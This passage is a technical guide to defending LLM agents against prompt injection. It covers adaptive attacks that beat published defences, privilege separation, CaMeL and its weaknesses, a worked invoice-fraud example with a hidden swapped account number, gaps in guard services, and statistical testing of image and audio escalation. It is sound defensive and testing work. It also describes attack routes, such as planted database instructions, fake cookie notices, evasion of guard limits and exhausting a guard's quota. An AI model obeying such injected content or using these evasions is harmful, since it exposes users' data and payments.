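In practice, *p* depends on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program writes an attack text, scores the result and uses the score to write better ones. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

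Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where trusted and untrusted text begin and end | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
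| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's task and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first two defenses had let through as little as 1% of a standard list of attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, as a group, succeeded in every scenario.

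Many successful attack texts looked like routine workplace notes or presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. A detector that caught such notes would also flag many legitimate ones.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When they tested detectors, they also gave the attack program the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not get. They tested each defence in a different setting, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The strongest models have also improved. In the Pictionary experiments, adaptive attacks in plain text worked far less often on Claude Opus 4.7 than attacks did in those tests, though still too often for an agent with access to a bank account.

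### The case for layered, imperfect defences

Defenders of layered security reply that making attacks succeed less often is worthwhile even without a guarantee. David C recommends marking outside text as data because it makes injection harder, and advises against any product that promises to stop injection. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors "useful—but limited", since they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

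Failed attempts also give the defender a chance to notice. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack in its early stages. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *q* and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

If *q* is 5% and half of all attempts succeed (*p* = 50%), the attacker wins about 95% of the time. If a filter lowers *p* to 1%, that falls to about 17%. The filter is therefore much more useful when somebody monitors the system.

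This calculation assumes that the attacker has to practise on the target. Often the attacker can instead open an account with the same product, or use a similar model, and refine the text where the victim's security team can't see the logs. The pictures in *Repeat-After-Me* often worked on models other than the one used to prepare them. Layered defences are therefore more useful against crude attacks sent to many people than against a patient attacker with one valuable target. David C's advice for the second case is that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk.

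### Separate models for trusted and untrusted material

The alternative is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would lose any tool that the stranger shouldn't be able to use.

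On its own, this rule makes many assistants useless, because people want them to read email and then act on it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, so the privileged model can refer to "the summary" without receiving its text. Ordinary code inserts the text when it displays the summary to the user.

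This works for summaries but fails when the next step depends on the content. The privileged model can't choose a free hour for the landlord's visit without access to the hour the landlord proposed.

### A reader that returns only typed values

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the quarantined reader may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. The software rejects everything else. The reader can return a date as a choice from a list of days.

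For the landlord's letter, a developer could define this form:

| Field | Allowed values | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| Day | One of the next 365 days | 14 January |
| Start | A whole hour from 8 to 18 | 10 |
| Purpose | Inspection, repair, viewing or other | Inspection |

The form has 365 × 11 × 4 = 16,060 possible results, none of which is a request for a passport. Even if the attacker uses the letter to take full control of the reader, they can only choose among those results. The privileged model receives the three values, checks the tenant's calendar and creates the entry.

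A whole-number field with no range limit can hold a number hundreds of digits long, and those digits can spell out a sentence in character codes that a capable model might decode. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short for this reason, and developers should also limit the range of every number.

Suppose the developer adds a free-text field called "note", because letters often contain useful details such as which door to use. The passport request fits in this field, so the protection is lost if the privileged model reads it. Jacob and colleagues, like Willison, handle such text by having code copy it into the calendar entry without the privileged model reading it. The instruction can still do harm there if the tenant reads the note and sends the passport, or if an assistant reads the entry the following week when somebody asks about the day's appointments. The note therefore has to keep its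 source label in the calendar.

Typed values can also be false. The letter's sender might give a false date to get the tenant to be at home, or away, that day. Jacob and colleagues place such deception outside their method's scope. Their shopping agent limits its effect somewhat by turning each review into two scores from 0 to 10 and using the median, so one dishonest review among many changes little.

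They tested the approach on three agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The tests used one fixed attack text per agent, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The design is better evidence, because it has no field that could carry an instruction. How much information it loses depends on how much of the task fits into a form. A meeting time fits completely, but a bug report loses most of the explanation that a programmer would rely on.

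### Flow labels and a fixed check before each action

Source labels record who wrote something, but a system that handles private material also needs to record who may read it. In Bhattarai and Vu's scheme, every item has a level such as untrusted, internal or confidential, and code blocks any transfer to a destination with a lower level. A confidential file can't go into an email to an outsider unless somebody first lowers its level in a separate, logged step.

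The last barrier stands between the model's decision and the tool. Bhattarai and Vu call it a command gate, and it works in three steps:

1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, such as sending an email, with typed parameters.
2. A program that contains no language model applies written rules to the action, its parameters, the user's identity and the labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".
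3. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter makes the actual call.

Persuasive text has no effect on the second step, because the program doesn't interpret it. Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the rules are correctly implemented and every action goes through the gate, no output from the model can cause a denied action. This follows almost directly from the definition, and the hard part is writing the rules. For example, if the rules let users email anyone, they also permit an email to the attacker triggered by an injected instruction.

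Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for such a gate, including wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of actions, but report no measurements. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures a similar gate for agents that run commands. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, and the gate denied 11.1% of legitimate actions. Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run, just as the gateway must deliver the same input it checked.

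*Kairos* (2026) describes a less disruptive check at the system boundary. It cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and when there was no attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with the check as without it. On more open-ended tasks, however, the share completed during an attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, combines a privileged model and a quarantined model with flow labels and policy checks. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the design. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from outside content, the interpreter queries the quarantined model and stores the result in a variable, labelled with its sources and permitted readers.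 Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

For the landlord's letter, the program would read the photograph, extract a date and create a calendar entry. The privileged model finishes writing the program before any component reads the letter, so the passport request can't add a line that sends an email.

The drawback is that the model has to plan without information that usually guides it. If a search returns nothing useful, an ordinary agent tries something else, while CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. A main agent shared the work among specialised agents, each running CaMeL with no policies set.

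| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks it didn't refuse) | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |

Stronger models lost less here. But on a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

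Other measurements of CaMeL vary widely because they use different models, adaptations and policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original version completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, because they made many of the tasks impossible. Asking the user to approve particular transfers could make some of these possible. CaMeL also uses more computation. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 for an undefended agent, but found that CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks.

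Losing a tenth of tasks to the protection may be acceptable for an assistant that pays invoices, but users of a general office assistant built on a weaker model would probably switch the protection off if they lost half.

### What a fixed plan still lets through

A fixed plan limits which steps can run, but outside content can still influence the choice between them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. These agents' plans often include a step to close any cookie notice. If an attacker puts a fake notice in an advertisement, the agent can click it and land on the attacker's site while still following its plan. Policies help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.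 Foerster and colleagues use consistency checks instead, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but they also designed attacks to expose the limits of both.

Protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The main agent and the database agent kept to their plans. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and planned the outside email too. The remedy is to put outside data in a separate field that the receiving agent's planner can't read. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, from 73.2%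 to 66.0%.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. If a user pastes an article with a hidden postscript and the application passes it all on as the user's words, the privileged model may write the postscript's instruction into the program. The interpreter will carry out the attacker's step as part of the trusted plan. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the request for suspicious phrases, but this has the weaknesses of any filter. It would be safer to give the privileged model only what the gateway has labelled as the user's own words and send everything else to the quarantined model.

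## A worked gateway and how to test it

Suppose an accounts clerk at a furniture maker uses an assistant that can make payments. The clerk types "Pay this timber invoice if the delivery matches it" and attaches the invoice as a PDF, a phone photograph of the delivery note, and a voice message from the supplier that a colleague forwarded. The invoice is for £4,180, which covers 38 oak boards at £110 each.

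### One request through every stage

The typed sentence comes from the clerk's logged-in session, which is good evidence of its source. The files come through the same session, but that shows only who uploaded them. The gateway opens each file in a sandbox, parses it strictly as the expected format and logs a hash of the original bytes (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). It then converts each item to its canonical form and compares the readings.

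| Input | Canonical form | Label | Decision | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed sentence | Normalised text | Clerk, authority 1 | Deliver | No characters changed |
| Invoice (PDF) | Images of the rendered pages | Unknown sender, authority 0 | Deliver, but hold any payment | Account ends in 4471 on the page and 9026 in the stored text |
| Delivery note (photograph) | Upright picture at the delivery size, without metadata | Unknown sender, authority 0 | Deliver | Rotated by 90°; location deleted; two text-recognition programs agree on 38 boards |
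| Voice message | Transcript with times and speaker labels | Unknown sender, authority 0 | Deliver the transcript only | One speaker; two recognisers differ in 3 of 41 words, none of them a name or number |

The two readings of the invoice differ in one word out of about 200, so only the exact match on account numbers catches the difference. A damaged font is an unlikely cause, because a faulty character table changes a digit the same way wherever the font uses it, and here one 4 became a 9 and the next became a 0. Someone probably added replacement text so that the clerk would see the genuine account and the model would receive a different one.

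The clerk's sentence authorises one payment. The gateway stores that permission as a record that lists the tool and the supplier, sets a maximum of £4,180 and expires when the task ends. The speaker in the voice message asks for payment today and says there is no need to ring and check. Those words have authority 0, so they can't waive a check, though the assistant may mention the deadline.

The content filters flag nothing, because nothing in the request is harmful or looks like an attack. The model then compares the invoice with the delivery note and finds 38 boards on both. When it proposes the payment, ordinary code finds the hold and prompts the clerk about the two account numbers. The clerk calls the supplier on the phone number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice, and learns that the account still ends in 4471. The log records the question, the answer, who closed the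 hold and the version of every parser and recogniser involved, so an investigator can repeat the run.

An attacker who also printed 9026 on the visible page would get past this check. The payment tool can still prevent the theft if it accepts only an amount and a supplier from the company's own list, and looks up the supplier's account itself. The assistant should have no tool for changing that list.

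### What OWASP and NIST ask for

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a guide to the main security risks with advice on each. Prompt injection is still first. According to *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), part of a Taiwanese series on AI security, the entry now covers images, audio, video and input that the user may never see.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a new collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defenders' efforts. Another possible reason is that these databases mostly list flaws in published software, so a successful injection against one company's private assistant may never appear there. The low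 count is therefore weak evidence that defences work.

Several other entries bear on the accounts assistant:

- Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe, rose from sixth place to third.
- OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers can discover any hidden context, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. A gateway's labels therefore shouldn't depend on a secret phrase in the prompt.
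- One crafted input can cause a lot of expensive computation, so OWASP recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. A limit on the number of requests wouldn't stop a 300-page "invoice" that the gateway has to render and read page by page.

OWASP's general advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone fools it.

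Control SI-10 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, requires an organisation to check the validity of the inputs it has listed. STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation* reproduces the text, which mentions character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values, and gives the example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100. In the accounts assistant, the amount, the supplier and the account number can all meet this standard.

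The rest of the invoice can't. The discussion of SI-10, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, says that screening inputs before they reach an interpreter prevents the interpreter from treating content as commands. Like escaping, that works for a database but not for a language model. The control has six optional enhancements, including predictable behaviour on invalid input and restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An invoice assistant can restrict formats, but it can't accept only trusted sources because most of its input comes from outsiders.

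FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, adds a stricter requirement to validate all inputs and document any exceptions, according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. The list of exceptions would be useful even to a company outside the programme, because it would have to include every type of file that passes through unchecked.

### What three guard services inspect

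Many developers handle the gateway's content filtering with a guard service, an outside classifier that screens prompts and answers. The table summarises what three large providers document, based mainly on Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The Microsoft page dates from when Prompt Shields was still in preview.

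| Input | Google Model Armor | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Prompt Shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Each prompt or answer on its own, without earlier turns; no decoding of Base64 or similar | Prompts and answers; some routes check for prompt attacks only inside input tags | A prompt of up to 10,000 characters, plus up to five documents with 10,000 characters in total |
| Images | One JPEG, PNG or BMP per request, up to 4 MB | Up to 20 PNG or JPEG files of 4 MB each; only the first 100 words of any writing | Text only; a separate image check covers sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm |
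| Audio and video | Not supported | No audio or video type in the guard's own input format | No audio input documented |
| Files | Text in PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and TXT files, but not the pictures inside them | No file type in the guard's own input format | Text that the application has extracted |

Model Armor would not screen the words in a scanned invoice, because the PDF contains only pictures. What Model Armor screens also depends on how the application connects to it. Google Cloud's *Overview* says that the direct interface accepts text, documents and images, while most ready-made integrations scan only text. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many models, sends documents to Model Armor but lets images through unscanned.

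Amazon's image option is off by default. A developer who copies AWS's sample code will check images for hateful, insulting, sexual and violent content, but will check only text for prompt attacks. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the prompt-attack filter does nothing on two of Amazon's interfaces unless the developer tags the user's input. If the developer tags the clerk's sentence but not the invoice's text, the filter checks the wrong item.

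Amazon's model interface also accepts more types of input than its guardrail does. AWS's *ContentBlock* lists documents, audio and video among the things a message can contain, and says the guardrail assesses "the entire message" if the developer marks nothing. But *GuardrailContentBlock* says only text or an image can be marked for the guardrail. Neither entry explains how the guardrail treats a PDF or a recording in an unmarked message, so a developer has to test it.

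Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* has separate checks for attacks by the user and attacks in third-party documents. In Microsoft's Foundry, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces its model's and, according to Microsoft, scans tool responses only if the developer has configured it to. Foundry's guardrails don't cover audio models such as Whisper. Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, which encodes outside documents in Base64 so that the model trusts them less. It is off by default, and the accounts assistant couldn't use it because it isn't yet available for agents.

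A gateway can close many of these gaps by converting inputs before it calls the guard. It can send recognised words, transcripts and decoded layers as text, and split long texts into overlapping pieces so that an instruction cut off in one piece appears whole in another. Conversion doesn't help with harmful pictures or sounds that contain no words, and no guard would flag the second account number, because an account number isn't an attack.

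### A test for modality escalation

The test gives a system the same instruction from the same source in several forms and compares how often the system obeys. Let *p*(*s*, *m*) be the share of instructions from source *s* that it obeys in form *m*, where *m* is typed text, an image, audio or a file. The escalation is

Δ(*s*, *m*) = *p*(*s*, *m*) − *p*(*s*, typed)

Test instructions from the user should be requests the assistant ought to refuse, such as a payment above the clerk's limit. Those from an outsider should ask for something harmless that the user didn't request, such as a call to a dummy tool. The "typed" version of an outsider's instructions should be plain text in the outsider's email, because typing them into the chat would change their source as well as their form.

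1. Write several hundred different instructions and produce each one in all four forms with identical words.
2. Send every version through the complete gateway with the same user task, source label and position in the conversation.
3. Record whether the gateway blocked the item, whether the model proposed the action and whether the tool carried it out.
4. In a separate run, ask the model to copy out the instruction. If it can't read the recording, a low rate of obedience is no sign of safety.

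Ordinary code should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking for the exact action the attacker wanted. General answer quality is a poor guide because a successful attack can leave other parts of the answer correct. Vivian describes an experiment in which instructions printed on medical images changed the diagnosis, while the model still named the organ and the type of scan correctly.

Suppose the system obeys 12 of 400 typed instructions (3.0%) and 30 of 400 pictured ones (7.5%). The difference is 4.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

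√(0.03 × 0.97/400 + 0.075 × 0.925/400) ≈ 0.0157

or 1.57 points. The 95% interval is 4.5 ± 1.96 × 1.57, which runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so this is good evidence of escalation, although the true difference could be small.

This calculation treats the two sets of trials as independent, but each instruction appears both as a picture and as text. If the system obeyed 8 instructions in both forms, it obeyed 22 only as pictures and 4 only as text. Analyzing the trials as pairs gives a narrower interval, from about 2.0 to 7.0 points.

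Repeating a few instructions many times has the opposite effect. Suppose the 400 trials in each form consist of 20 instructions run 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same instruction. The 400 trials then contain as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −2.2 and 11.2 points, so the same counts would no longer show escalation.

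The sample size also limits what the test can detect. With 400 trials per form, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 7.5%, but detecting a rise from 3% to 4% with the same reliability takes about 5,300. Finding no difference in a small test therefore doesn't show that the forms are equal. It is better to agree in advance on the largest acceptable escalation, and to pass the system only if the whole interval lies below it.

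Many tests will end with no successful attacks. If the attacks' true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a test with no successes is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, a company that receives 2,000 supplier files a month could face 20 successful attacks a month if every file carried such an attack. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same 5% level takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even then, the result covers only attacks like those in the test, so testers should also adapt attacks to each form of input separately.

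A system that follows half of an outsider's instructions in every form would show no escalation. The test therefore needs a limit on the rate at which the system follows such instructions in each form, as well as on the differences between forms.

### Marker files, ordinary inputs and failures

Marker files show which parts of an input reach the model. A tester can make a PDF with a different tree name in each place: "maple" on the visible page, "cedar" in invisible text, "birch" in the replacement text, "willow" in the metadata and "rowan" in the file name. The tester then asks the assistant to list every tree. If the answer includes "cedar", the system extracts stored text. If it includes "rowan", the file name reaches the prompt. A missing name is weaker evidence because the model may have left it out, so the tester should also check the canonical form in the gateway's log.

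Vivian suggests similar questions for any upload feature. Does the system crop, compress, rotate or resize the picture? Does it include alternative text? Which version takes priority when the stored text, the recognised text and the picture conflict, and can the user see that version? Testers can answer some of these questions with marker pictures that have words near the edges and in several sizes. For audio, they can use marker recordings with a different word in each channel.

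Testers can also use markers to check a guard's documented limits. They can put a sentence that the guard reliably blocks after the first 100 words in an image or the first 10,000 characters of a document. Delivery notes with printed terms easily exceed 100 words.

The test set also needs plenty of legitimate inputs. AWS recommends automated test suites that include valid prompts as well as harmful ones, and Google Cloud gives similar advice. The accounts assistant's set should include invoices in every language its suppliers use, right-to-left text, names that need invisible joiners, poor phone photographs and recordings of speakers with many accents. Microsoft has trained and tested Prompt Shields on eight languages, which don't include Arabic, Hindi or Polish, and says quality may vary in others.

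Testers should report the rate of false holds for each group. Suppose a gateway wrongly holds 20 of 1,000 ordinary invoices, or 2%. If 50 of the 1,000 are in Polish and the gateway wrongly holds 10 of them, the rate is 20% for invoices in Polish and about 1% for the rest.

Testers should deliberately switch the guard off, delay its answers or make it return errors to check how the gateway handles failures. If an application sends an image to Model Armor in a region without image support, the result field contains "FAILURE". An application that only looks for a positive finding will treat that as a clean result. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an answer without a block signal doesn't prove that screening took place. The log should therefore distinguish "clean", "flagged" and "not checked".

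An attacker may be able to cause such failures by using up Model Armor's quota, which by default is 1,200 calls a minute for each project. If the accounts gateway makes six calls per request (one for each of the four items, one for the tool result and one for the answer), 200 requests a minute use up the quota. An outsider could try to trigger that many requests by flooding a mailbox that the assistant processes automatically.

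API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that by default blocks a request when the guard fails or times out. The time limit applies to each call, not to the whole check. The gateway splits long texts into pieces of at most 10,000 characters, so a 25,000-character text needs at least three calls. If each call has a three-second limit and they run one after another, the check could take nine seconds. Blocking on failure is the right default for payments. For a summary, the assistant could carry on without its tools and tell the user that the check didn't run.

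Some guards only report what they find. Google Cloud's direct interface and the one described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* both work this way. The application must do the blocking, so the test should confirm that it stops the payment when the guard's reply contains a flag.

### When to test again

A new parser version can start returning text that the old one left out, and a new model may follow instructions in images that the old model didn't follow. These two changes need different tests.

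| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| PDF parser or text-recognition program | Marker files, ordinary documents, comparison of readings |
| Image or audio library | Marker pictures and recordings, ordinary photographs and speech |
| Tokeniser or chat template | Imitated role markers, invisible characters, all scripts |
| Model or system prompt | The full escalation test, with newly adapted attacks |
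| Guard service or its settings | Known good and bad inputs, documented limits, failures and timeouts |

Hosted services can change without notice. A few dozen marker files take little time to process, so a gateway can run them every day. The canonical form of a marker file should stay exactly the same until someone changes the software, so any difference deserves investigation.

Obedience rates vary by chance and are much harder to monitor. If a model obeyed 12 of 400 typed instructions before an update and 18 of 400 afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.1 to 4.1 percentage points. The tester would need more trials to tell whether the update made the model worse. Until then, the operator can keep the old model in service, or let the new one read invoices without access to the payment tool.
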